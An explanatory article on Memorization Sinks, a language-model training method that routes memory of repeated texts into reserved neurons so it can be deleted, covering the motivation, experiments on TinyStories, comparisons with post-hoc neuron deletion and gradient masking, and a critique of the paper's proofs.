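# Memorization sinks: training language models so that memorized text can be removed

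## The problem of memorized text and how memorization sinks work

Memorization sinks (MemSinks) are neurons that developers set aside during a language model's training so that its memory of often-repeated texts collects in a known place and can be deleted afterwards. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced the method at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Ordinary training can spread the memory of a text over neurons that the model also needs for language in general, and removing the text from the finished model then tends to damage its general ability as well.

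### Why models memorize repeated text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For a single token it is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and a loss near zero means that the model predicts the text almost perfectly. Validation loss is the loss on texts that the developers kept out of training, and it is used to measure general language ability. Memorization is knowledge of one particular training text, and it results in a much lower loss on that text than on similar texts that were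 not in the training data.

A model can recite a text only if its loss on that text is very low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that a model assigning 90% probability to each token of a 50-token passage has only about a 0.5% chance of producing the whole passage. They use "extraction" to mean reproducing training text in a model's output. Memorization is broader, since a model can store much of a text that no simple prompt brings out.

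Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each batch of text to lower the loss on that batch. If a text appears only once, later adjustments for thousands of other texts undo most of its effect on the weights. When a text appears hundreds of times, the model trains on it again before the effect of the previous copy has faded. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorization grows more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize texts with few copies.

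Memorizing text also seems to draw on a model's general skill. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* planted sequences in the training data and found that models further along in training memorized more of them. The same models had more trouble memorizing sequences whose tokens had been shuffled. The paper concludes that verbatim memory is probably tied to language ability, which would make it hard to remove memorized text without harming that ability.

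Memorization threatens privacy because a user can extract sensitive information from a model by prompting it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists repetition among the strongest influences on this risk. A single attempt can understate the risk, because a passage that does not appear when the model always picks its most likely token may still appear when a user samples many answers.

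The copyright question is whether a model that has memorized a book contains a copy of it. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some of them, and when given the first few words of the first Harry Potter book, it reproduced nearly all the rest. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. They expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy only if the text is easy to extract.

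European courts have already split on how copyright applies to model weights. In November 2025, a Munich court held that memorization of song lyrics in OpenAI's models was itself an act of reproduction, as Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. OpenAI decided to appeal. Within days of that ruling, the High Court in London took the opposite view in a case about Stability AI's image generator, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. If the Munich view prevails, a filter that blocks recitation will not be enough, because the text will still be in the weights.

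### Why not simply remove the copies?

The obvious remedy is deduplication, or deleting the extra copies before training, and it works well against memorization. The *Landscape* survey cites a comparison in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data.

But developers also repeat scarce kinds of text to give them more weight. A model learns little about stories from a few thousand short ones in a corpus of a billion tokens if each appears once. The number of copies can also indicate quality. The experiments in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) suggest that heavily duplicated web documents tend to be better than average, and a sample that kept the duplicates beat one drawn after full deduplication. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a multilingual dataset, found that deduplication usually helped, though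 by very different amounts across languages. Repeating documents again, guided by how many copies had originally existed, improved results even for languages that had gained little or nothing from deduplication.

Repeating data is useful only within limits. In the tests for *MiniMax-01* (2025), high-quality data could be used for about four training passes without harm, while low-quality data did damage after two. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found greater harm from exact copies. When repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens, the most damaging number of repeats left the largest model performing only as well as a model trained without repeats would have with two-thirds of the computing. Keeping copies therefore makes sense when the text is good and scarce. MemSinks is designed for such text, allowing the developer to keep the repetition and try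 to discard only the resulting memorization.

### Removing text from a finished model

Most current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. In the small model that Ghosal and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the MLP expands a list of 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 1,024. The 4,096 values in the middle are the hidden neurons. Deleting a neuron here means setting its value to zero, which removes its contribution to the output. Earlier research had suggested that these hidden layers are an important store of facts and memorized text.

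Developers who find memorized text in a finished model can try to retrain all its weights against the text. The simplest method reverses training to raise the loss on the unwanted passage. Some versions also keep the loss low on other texts, and others train the model to prefer a harmless substitute. These methods all take computation and often extra data, and they tend to damage more than the model's memory of the target text. The removal can also be shallow. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) cites studies in which a little further training brought the text back, and one in which quantization did. Quantization is a routine step that stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, so the text can return without anyone trying to recover it.

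The alternative is to find the neurons that store the text and delete only those. Researchers score each hidden neuron by how much it contributes to the model's prediction of the passage, rank the neurons in each layer, and set the top few percent to zero. This takes little compute and leaves the other weights unchanged. It has worked for personal information and for passages with a distinctive trigger, but it depends on the text being stored in neurons that do little else. Ghosal and colleagues argue that natural prose usually isn't stored this way, because the model memorizes it with the same components it uses to predict language in general. They call this mechanistic entanglement.

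Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes a newer approach, which edits directions in the weights and aims to reduce memorization while keeping reasoning intact. Goodfire's researchers also found a spectrum between pure memory and pure reasoning. Some abilities, including mathematics, seemed to rely on the directions most involved in memorization.

### From wrong labels to repeated stories

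With MemSinks, the developer decides before training where memories should go, instead of searching for them afterward. The idea grew out of dropout, which sets a new random selection of neurons to zero at each training step. Arpit, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, had already found that well-tuned dropout made networks worse at fitting noise without making them worse on real data.

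Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, replaced the random selection with a fixed one. They worked with image classifiers and gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing the image. In an ordinarily trained network, they had to remove an average of about 5 neurons to change the answer for a wrongly labelled image and about 16 for a correctly labelled one, and these neurons were scattered over many layers. This suggested that reserving a small number of neurons for memorization might be enough. In their "example-tied dropout", a fraction of each layer is active for every image, and each image also has a small set of neurons that are active only for that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the image-specific neurons.

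On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network reproduced 99.3% of its wrong training labels before the switch and 3.1% after it. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and most of the images it newly got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabelled. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A comparable network with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels.

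Wrong labels are a favorable case, however. Maini and colleagues found that the weight updates from the two groups of images pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the network could lose the wrong labels without losing much general knowledge. By contrast, most of what helps a model predict a repeated story (grammar, vocabulary, the usual plot of a children's tale) also helps it predict other stories.

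Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan addressed this harder case in a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*. They reported that memorized sequences are not naturally confined to particular neurons unless the sequences are highly atypical. They proposed "sequence-tied dropout", which uses labels that identify repeated texts. The ICML paper of the same year developed the method under the name MemSinks.

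### The method step by step

The developer first splits the hidden neurons of every MLP into two groups. A fraction g are shared neurons, which are active on every text, and the rest are sink neurons. Attention and the other parts of the transformer are unchanged, so they also learn from every text and remain when the developer removes the sink neurons.

Every document in the training data gets a sequence ID, whether or not it is repeated. In the small experiments, the ID was the story's number in the dataset. In the larger runs, Ghosal and colleagues used a hash of the document's tokens, a short code that is always the same for the same tokens. Exact copies therefore get the same ID without anyone having to look for them. But a copy with a small change will normally get a different hash, and the method then treats it as a new text.

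The ID seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a mask, a list of ones and zeros that switches on a fraction p of the sinks and switches off the others. The same seed always gives the same mask, so the developer can generate masks during training instead of storing them. Training data for large models usually runs one document straight into the next, so for the larger runs Ghosal and colleagues attached an ID to each token, interleaved the IDs with the tokens in the data stream, and wrote a generator that could produce many masks at once. To save work, they used the same mask in every layer.

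Training then goes ahead as usual, with one extra multiplication. If x is the input to the MLP, W₁ and W₂ are its two weight matrices, φ is the nonlinear function and m is the mask (with ones for all shared neurons), the output is

W₂ (m ⊙ φ(W₁x)),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A sink with a zero in the mask adds nothing to the prediction, and its weights receive no gradient from that text. When the text comes round again, the same sinks are on and receive the next update.

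After training, the developer sets all the sinks to zero and keeps the shared neurons. The model needs no further training, and it needs no IDs when people use it. Zeroing the sinks deletes their memory of every text at once, including texts nobody wanted removed. Ghosal and colleagues left the removal of single texts to later work, and their 2026 paper addresses it.

Removing the sink neurons could harm the model, because at least some of them were active at any point in training. The design reduces this risk by training the shared neurons on all the data, including repeated texts. Each sink is also inactive most of the time, so the shared neurons have little chance to become dependent on it, a problem known as co-adaptation. But the model never runs without any sinks during training, so these protections had to be tested by experiment, and they were largely sufficient in the small models.

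Mixture-of-experts models also activate only some of their neurons at a time. Such a model contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router is trained, usually under a constraint that spreads the work evenly, so nobody chooses which experts will handle a given document. Studies that Ghosal and colleagues cite found that experts tend to specialize in low-level features of syntax and often duplicate one another, although other work found some specialization by language or broad topic. In MemSinks, the mask uses each document's ID to assign it to particular neurons before training starts, regardless of its content.

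### A worked example

The numbers from the small model show how much protection the masks give. Ghosal and colleagues publish the settings; the counts here are arithmetic from those settings, not measurements. With 4,096 hidden neurons per layer and g = 0.7, there are about 2,867 shared neurons and 1,229 sinks. With p = 0.3, each story activates about 369 of the sinks. (In one place the paper calls p a dropout ratio, but its later definition and its mathematics both treat p as the fraction switched on.)

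Two stories share about 111 sinks, which is 30% of each story's set. According to the project page for *Memorization Sinks* (2025), each text would ideally have its own neurons, but the model would then have to grow with the number of texts. Choosing each text's sinks at random from a shared pool requires fewer neurons. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose 369 sinks out of 1,229, so two texts will practically never get the same set.

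The training data consisted of 100 stories shown 128 times each and 20,000 stories shown once, for a total of 32,800 presentations. For one of the repeated stories, the table counts the presentations that can change a shared neuron and those that can change one of the story's sinks.

| Presentations | Shared neuron | One of the story's sinks |
|---|---|---|
| The story itself | 128 | 128 |
| The other 99 repeated stories | 12,672 | about 3,800 |
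| Stories shown once | 20,000 | about 6,000 |
| All other texts together | 32,672 | about 9,800 |
| Other texts for each showing of the story | about 255 | about 77 |

Both neurons train on the story 128 times. Between repetitions, the shared neuron also trains on about 255 other stories on average, and the sink neuron on about 77. Those updates partly undo what each neuron stored about the original story, so the sink neuron keeps more of what it learns from each repetition. They do not erode general knowledge of language in the same way, because the other stories reinforce it.

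This difference leads to a second effect, which Ghosal and colleagues describe most clearly in their 2026 paper. Once the sinks predict the story well, the loss on it is low, so training on it produces only small updates. The shared neurons then learn little more of the story, while training on other texts continues to erode what they had already learned. The 2025 paper also formalizes the forgetting argument for a simplified network.

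A factor of about 3.3 is a modest advantage. Shared neurons can still memorize, so the separation depends on the sinks keeping that advantage. The choice of p therefore matters. At p = 0.7, a sink would go through about 179 other texts between showings of a story, much closer to the shared neuron's 255. At p = 0.1, the figure would fall to about 26, but each story would have only 123 sinks to hold it.

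## Controlled experiments on small models trained on short stories

Ghosal and colleagues tried three approaches on the same small model: deleting memorized text after ordinary training, forcing it into separate neurons by masking gradients, and training with MemSinks.

### One model and two sets of stories

The model has about 344 million weights in 24 layers, much like OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 Medium. It was trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories written by larger language models. Ghosal and colleagues picked the 100 repeated stories at random and showed each one 128 times, so repeats made up 39% of the stories in the training run. The other 20,000 stories appeared once each, and the whole run came to about 16 million tokens.

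In a second version of the dataset, each of the 100 repeated stories had a canary, a string of random tokens, attached to it. Canaries are common in memorization research because a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Books and news articles are more like the plain stories, in which many of the words are predictable from ordinary knowledge of English.

Ghosal and colleagues judged each removal by its effect on two losses. The loss on the repeated texts should rise, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on them. The validation loss should stay the same, and any increase counts as model degradation.

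The setting makes memorization easy because the model is large for the amount of text it was trained on. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, which would be nearly 7 billion tokens for this model, or 430 times as many as it got. A model with this much spare capacity can probably lose some neurons without performing much worse, so the experiments may understate how much the method would hurt the performance of a fully trained model.

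During ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories and the validation loss fell together. Networks trained on wrong labels tend to learn the general pattern first and memorize the errors later, so a developer can stop training in between. With natural stories there was no such gap, and stopping early would also have limited the model's general ability.

### Deleting neurons after ordinary training

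For post-hoc removal, Ghosal and colleagues used two methods and the published code from *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023). Both methods score the hidden neurons to choose which to delete, but compute the scores differently.

Hard Concrete finds the scores by training a mask. It freezes the model's weights, multiplies each hidden neuron by an adjustable value m, and searches for the mask that minimizes

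L(m) + λR(m),

where L is the loss on the passage with the mask in place, R is a penalty that grows with the number of neurons left on, and λ sets the balance between them. The search keeps only neurons that the model needs to recite the passage. During training, the method draws the mask values from a probability distribution that pushes them toward 0 or 1, because in the end each neuron will be either on or off.

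Integrated Gradients needs no training. It scales the hidden neurons up from zero to their actual values in small steps (16 in these experiments) and measures at each step how sensitive the prediction is to each neuron. The accumulated sensitivity is the neuron's score.

Chang and colleagues had already tested whether such methods find the right neurons. They forced Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to store a new sentence in a randomly chosen 0.1% of its neurons. When each method selected 0.5% of the neurons, Hard Concrete found 82% of the chosen ones and Integrated Gradients found 40%. Text that the model had memorized in its original training was harder to isolate. Deleting the top 0.5% of neurons from Hard Concrete cut the model's accuracy on the target passage by 58 percentage points, but also cut its accuracy on other memorized passages by 15 points. With Integrated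 Gradients, the drops were 32 and 5 points. The damage was greatest for related texts, so deleting one mailing address also impaired the model's memory of others. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the methods were imprecise or the model stored related passages in the same neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the small model. Deleting the neurons identified by Integrated Gradients or Hard Concrete raised the loss on the repeated texts, so both methods had found relevant neurons. Integrated Gradients removed canaries very effectively and with little damage, but was much less effective on natural stories. Hard Concrete did more damage overall and removed neither kind of text well. With either method, removing natural stories harmed the model more than removing canaries.

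The damage to validation loss is better evidence than the rise in loss on the removed text, because that loss should rise more for canaries than for natural stories even if both removals are equally complete. If canary tokens are drawn evenly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a model that never trained on a canary has a loss of about 10.8 per token (the natural logarithm of 50,257). The same model can already predict much of an unfamiliar children's story. The validation loss supports the claim that natural stories are more entangled with general ability.

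In the story experiments, Ghosal and colleagues did not test unlearning methods that retrain the model's weights, or methods that delete individual weights instead of whole neurons. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, had compared 17 methods, including both kinds. One of their own, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask over individual weights and adds a penalty for picking weights the model needs for other text.

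The table gives some of their results for a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They planted some passages with random token errors and others in which a trigger is followed by one token repeated to the end. A passage counts as memorized if the model completes it exactly. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Passages with errors still memorized | Perplexity | Trigger passages still memorized | Perplexity |
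|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0% | 64.5 | 100% | 63.1 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |
| Further training on corrected and other data | 0% | 51.8 | 0% | 57.9 |

Further training worked best but took about an hour, while BalancedSubnet took a minute and a half on the passages with errors. So stronger baselines than Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients were available. However, the planted passages resemble canaries more than natural stories, so these results don't show that BalancedSubnet could remove a memorized story cleanly. The MemSinks experiments don't show whether it could either, and their finding about post-hoc removal applies only to the two methods tested.

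### Forcing memorization into separate neurons

If memorized text is hard to find after training, the developer could try to control where the model stores it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed doing this with gradient masking. All neurons take part in every prediction, but a mask blocks weight updates from chosen data to chosen parts of the network.

Ghosal and colleagues adapted the idea to repeated stories. They divided each layer's hidden neurons into a memorization group, which only the repeated stories updated, and a general group, which only the other stories updated. They tried giving 70%, 90% and 95% of the neurons to the general group. Even before any neurons were deleted, the model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended with a clearly higher validation loss. Deleting the memorization neurons raised the loss further, and this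 increase grew as training went on.

The model did poorly before deletion because the general neurons never trained on the repeated stories, and so learned nothing about language in general from them. More surprisingly, deletion did damage too, because the general neurons had trained with the memorization neurons switched on and had adjusted to their output. MemSinks is meant to avoid this co-adaptation, which Ghosal and colleagues analyze mathematically in a simplified network.

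Ghosal and colleagues' version was stricter than the original, however. In the story experiment by Cloud and colleagues, text to be kept could update all the neurons, including those due for deletion. They also expected deletion to do damage, and repaired it with a little further training on text to be kept. In their model with 0.7 billion weights, where they tried to isolate knowledge of virology, deletion alone raised the loss by 1.7 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.9 on ordinary educational web pages. After 32 steps of further training, the increase on the web pages was only 0.03. On the biology texts it was still 0.18, even after the researchers had trained the model on two of them. Ghosal and colleagues measured their model directly after deletion, so their result shows the damage before any such repair.

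*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of gradient masking, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which is designed to prevent the damage during training. As before, text to be forgotten updates only the removable weights. When the model trains on text known to be worth keeping, SGTM switches those weights off, so the model has to learn to predict without them. Text with uncertain labels is used for ordinary training.

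Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons in each layer, and switched these off for a tenth of the non-biology text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than either comparison model. An ordinary model could have reached the same loss as the SGTM model on general topics with about 6% less training compute (5% in one part of the paper), and the same loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science with 38% less.

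They then trained the models on biology again to see how fast the knowledge came back. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the loss of an ordinary model, as many as the model with the strictest filtering. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of unwanted text, needed only 13 million. The SGTM model did regain some of the biology quickly at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow.

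SGTM weakens the case against gradient masking because it shows that a model can learn to work without the weights it will lose. But it doesn't directly test the finding about repeated stories. SGTM removes a subject area by putting all of that subject into one fixed set of weights and keeping the rest of the model from learning from the text to be forgotten. This makes sense for removing biology, but with repeated stories it would discard the general lessons the developer repeated them to teach.

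Shilov and colleagues also tried a variant that they say closely resembles MemSinks, in which the attention layers and the second half of each MLP learned from all the text. It preserved general ability better than full SGTM, but its overall trade-off was worse than that of SGTM or either filter. This hints that memory can leak into the parts that MemSinks leaves shared. But the variant had no sequence IDs and the task had no repeated texts, so the experiment lacked the mechanism that is supposed to keep memorization in the sinks.

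### Training with MemSinks

An earlier test gave some reason to doubt that the approach would work for language. Sakarvadia and colleagues applied the example-tied dropout of Maini and colleagues to their small Wikipedia model. It stopped all memorization of the planted passages, but the model failed to learn ordinary text, and its perplexity was infinite. On arithmetic sequences, accuracy fell from 97% to about 42%. Unlike example-tied dropout, MemSinks draws each text's neurons from a common pool, but no experiment has established whether this explains its better results.

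Ghosal and colleagues used the settings from the worked example (g = 0.7 and p = 0.3). After they deleted all the sinks, the MemSinks model had a validation loss comparable to that of an ordinary model trained on the same data, despite having 30% fewer hidden neurons. Its loss was also lower than that of a model trained without the repeated stories. The shared part of the model had therefore learned something general from the 100 repeated stories, which did not happen with gradient masking.

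Deleting the sinks only partly removed the memorized stories. The ordinary model had a loss near zero on the repeated stories, while the MemSinks model's loss after deletion was roughly 66% of that of a model that had never memorized them. For illustration, suppose the model without memorization has a loss of 1.5 on these stories, which means it gives the correct next token a typical probability of 22%. The MemSinks model would then have a loss of about 1.0, for a typical probability of 37%. At that level it is very unlikely to recite a long passage, but someone comparing losses could still suspect that the story was in the training data. Because the loss is an average, the model could also still have a few passages memorized. Ghosal and colleagues left tests against deliberate extraction for future work.

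The remaining memory must be in the shared neurons, the attention layers or other parts that every story updates. Late in training, the loss on the repeated stories, measured without the sinks, began to rise. This suggests that the shared parts stored some memorized text early on and later lost it, as the account of learning and forgetting behind MemSinks predicts. The rise also means that the 66% depends on when training stops.

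MemSinks removed more memorized text than Hard Concrete or Integrated Gradients for a given amount of damage to the model. Unlike those post-hoc methods, it requires the developer to choose it before training and, in this version, to delete the memory of all texts together. Ghosal and colleagues also tuned MemSinks over four values each of g and p, in addition to the learning rate and weight decay that they tuned for ordinary training. They picked the settings with the lowest validation loss after deletion, which gives MemSinks some advantage on that measure, and didn't use the loss on the repeated stories to choose.

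### Changing the settings

Ghosal and colleagues then varied the activation ratio p, the size of the model and the reliability of the sequence IDs. They looked mainly at the loss on the repeated stories after deleting the sinks. A higher loss means that more of the memorization had gone into the sinks.

The method worked over a range of activation ratios and did best at p = 0.3. It failed at p = 0.7, probably because other stories overwrote too much of what each sink had stored.

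MemSinks isolated memorization in models of every size tested, but it raised validation loss more in smaller models, compared with ordinary models of the same size. This is likely because a small model has less capacity to spare when it loses its sinks. Even so, Ghosal and colleagues report a better trade-off than with the post-hoc methods. The trend is encouraging for large models, but all the models tested were trained on very little text for their size. A large model trained on trillions of tokens may have no more spare capacity than a small one here.

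To test how MemSinks handles unreliable IDs, the researchers gave a repeated story a wrong ID with a set probability each time it appeared. MemSinks tolerated error rates of up to 10%, at which a story still activates its own sinks in about 115 of its 128 appearances. At 50%, a story activates its own sinks in only about 64 appearances, and the method isolated memorization much less well.

Random errors of this kind are milder than the problem of near-copies in web data, which always get different sinks because their hashes differ. Two versions of a text with 64 copies each might still be manageable, since each version would build up a memory in its own set of sinks. But if all 128 copies differ slightly, no set of sinks trains on the same text twice, while the shared neurons train on nearly the same text 128 times.

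## The mathematical argument and the training dynamics

Ghosal and colleagues also give three mathematical results on why memorized text is hard to remove from an ordinary model, why deletion did damage after gradient masking, and why memorization should collect in the sinks. All three treat a single simplified layer and one repeated example, so they can show that a mechanism is possible but not how strong it is in a transformer. The small worked examples and the corrections to formulas below are not in the paper and come from checking its printed proofs.

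### Why ordinary training might entangle memories

The simplified layer is f(x) = W₂W₁x, an MLP without its nonlinear function. It can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, with the weights given by the product W = W₂W₁. With enough input dimensions, many different choices of W fit the training data perfectly. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, worked out which one training finds. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for a network whose first layer starts with orthogonal rows and whose second layer starts at zero. If the loss is the squared error and there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples, W converges to the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

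Ghosal and colleagues apply this to a network whose input features are either shared by many texts or unique to the repeated text. Let W* be the smallest-norm fit to the other texts, and Δ the change in output needed to memorize the repeated one. A disentangled solution attaches all of Δ to the unique features. This adds ‖Δ‖² to the squared norm, and a developer could later delete the memorized text without affecting any other text. An entangled solution spreads Δ over the r directions that W* already uses and one new direction. Spreading a correction out lowers its sum of squares, and under the paper's assumptions the squared norm grows by at most 2‖Δ‖²/r. For r greater than 2, this is less than ‖Δ‖², so gradient flow won't end at the disentangled solution.

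The argument works only if an entangled solution with such a low norm exists and fits all the data, which the paper assumes. A small example illustrates this with two general features and one unique feature, written (s₁, s₂, u). An ordinary text has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the smallest weights that fit it are also (1, 0, 0). Adding a repeated text with features (1, 1, 1) and target 3 changes the smallest weights to (1, 1, 1). The ordinary text still fixes the first weight at 1, so the other two must add up to 2, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Half of the correction is now on a general feature, so deleting the unique weight leaves (1, 1, 0) instead of the original (1, 0, 0).

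If the repeated text instead has features (1, 0, 1) and the same target, the smallest weights are (1, 0, 2). The whole correction is on the unique feature, so deleting that feature restores the original weights exactly.

These examples have a single output, which violates some of the paper's other assumptions, but the same rule holds for any number of outputs. The smallest-norm correction lies along the part of the repeated text's features that no weighted combination of the other texts' features can reproduce. The correction includes a general feature only to the extent that the other texts don't cover it.

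This is hard to reconcile with the claim that natural text is especially entangled. A typical children's story shares its grammar, vocabulary and plot with thousands of others, so the other texts should cover most of its general features. The correction would then apply mostly to its unique features. The small model also did not meet the conditions of the theorem by Varre and colleagues, since it trained on far more stories than its MLPs have inputs.

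The experimental finding that natural stories are harder to remove than canaries doesn't depend on this theorem, but the cause of that difference is less certain than the paper suggests. A real model may have no feature unique to one story, and may have to recognize the story from a combination of ordinary features.

### Why deletion does damage after gradient masking

Under gradient masking, the general neurons can come to depend on the memorization neurons. For example, suppose the memorization neurons have learned a repeated text, and on a similar text with target 1 they contribute 0.4 to the output. Training stops adjusting the general neurons once they supply the remaining 0.6, so after the memorization neurons are deleted, the model predicts 0.6 instead of 1.

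Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for the linear layer, training only W₂ and starting it at zero. The network sees the repeated text once and then takes N steps on other texts at learning rate γ, which sets the size of each update. They compare the network after deletion with one that never saw the repeated text. If c is the smallest similarity between any two examples (their dot product, which the proof takes to be positive), the outputs for an input x differ by at least

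Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺc²‖x‖.

The informal version of the theorem gives a lower bound of a constant times N, and the paper concludes that co-adaptation increases with further training. The full bound doesn't support this for long runs, because it peaks near N = 1/γ and then falls toward zero. This decline doesn't show that co-adaptation shrinks, since a lower bound only rules out smaller values. When all the later texts are identical, the gap is exactly 1 − (1 − γ)ᴺ times what the memorization neurons contribute to the output. The table compares the bound with this exact gap for γ = 0.01.

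| Later steps (N) | Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺ, from the lower bound | Exact gap for identical texts, as a share of the memorization neurons' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | nearly 100% |

In this case co-adaptation grows and then levels off, which is compatible with the growing damage in the experiment. But the match is loose, because the theorem covers only one showing of one text, while in the experiment the repeated stories kept changing the memorization neurons.

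The proof also relies on a faulty lemma, which requires every combination of training examples to overlap with each example. Some combinations are orthogonal to one of the examples, so the bound can fail for some inputs, although the mechanism doesn't depend on the lemma.

MemSinks could suffer from the same problem, because its shared neurons always train with some sinks switched on. The paper has no theorem about how much the two co-adapt. If the texts are identical and a sink with a fixed contribution is active on a fraction p of them, deleting it would leave an average gap of about p times that contribution. At p = 0.3 the gap is 30% of the contribution, whereas under gradient masking it would approach 100%. By this estimate, the masks reduce co-adaptation but don't eliminate it. The small model's validation loss after deletion is better evidence that the remaining co-adaptation is tolerable.

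### Why memories should collect in the sinks

MemSinks depends on ordinary training to erase memorized text from the shared neurons. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) measured this kind of erasure in classification networks. It counted a "forgetting event" whenever a network misclassified a training example it had previously classified correctly. Some examples were forgotten many times and others never.

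Language models show similar behavior. Leybzon and Kervadec, in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found texts that models memorized, forgot and memorized again, though texts memorized early in training tended to stay memorized. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested forgetting directly by inserting randomly chosen texts into the training data of six models, each with 1 billion weights, during different phases of training. They found that a model can forget text that stops appearing. However, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, found that the time since a model last saw a sequence does not by itself determine whether the model has memorized it.

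Ghosal and colleagues analyze forgetting in the same linear layer, again training only W₂, but with the loss that language models use. The repeated example is now a context with one correct next token. The layer gives every token a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. An update on another text raises the logit of that text's next token and lowers all other logits. After m updates on other texts, the logit of the repeated example's token has fallen by at least γmεc_min, where ε is the smallest similarity between the hidden activations of the repeated example and those of any other text, and c_min is a lower limit on the probability the model gives any token.

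The proof requires that no other text has the same next token as the repeated example, which is why the other texts interfere with the memory of that example. If many stories continue "once upon a" with "time", they reinforce one another, and the shared neurons keep the phrase as general knowledge. The theorem therefore applies to the parts of a story where similar contexts in other stories are followed by different words.

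The final theorem adds up the gains and losses over a whole training run of N steps, k of them on the repeated example. At the end, the two groups of neurons contribute these amounts to the logit of the memorized token:

- shared neurons: at most γk(1 − c_min) − γ(N − k)εc_min
- sink neurons: at least γk(1 − c_max) − γ(N − k)pεc_max

In each line, the first term is what the layer learns from the repeated example and the second is what other texts erase. The upper limit on any token's probability is c_max. The sinks lose less because, on average, each other text activates only a fraction p of them. If ε is the same for both groups, as the paper assumes for convenience, the sinks are certain to hold more of the memory when

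p < c_min/c_max − k(c_max − c_min) / ((N − k)εc_max).

The printed condition omits the division by εc_max, which makes it too lenient because εc_max is normally less than 1. The sink formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which has to allow for the worst interference. Its ε should therefore be the largest similarity between the examples, but the paper defines it as the smallest. The formula also omits the squared size of the sinks' activations, which determines how much the sinks' contribution can grow each time the model is trained on the text.

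That omission could matter a lot. In the small model, about 369 of the 3,236 hidden neurons active on a story are sinks, or 11%. If all active neurons respond with similar strength, each time the model trains on the story, the shared neurons' contribution grows nearly eight times as much as the sinks'. At p = 0.3, training on other texts would have to erase about 90% of what the shared neurons learned before the two groups held equal amounts. This is only a rough estimate for one linear layer, but it suggests that forgetting has to be nearly complete for the sinks to hold most of a memory.

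The missing factor also captures a drawback of a small p, which is that fewer sinks are active for each text and less learning happens in them. This drawback may be why p = 0.3 worked better than 0.1 in the experiments. Without the factor, the printed formula implies that a smaller p is always better for the sinks.

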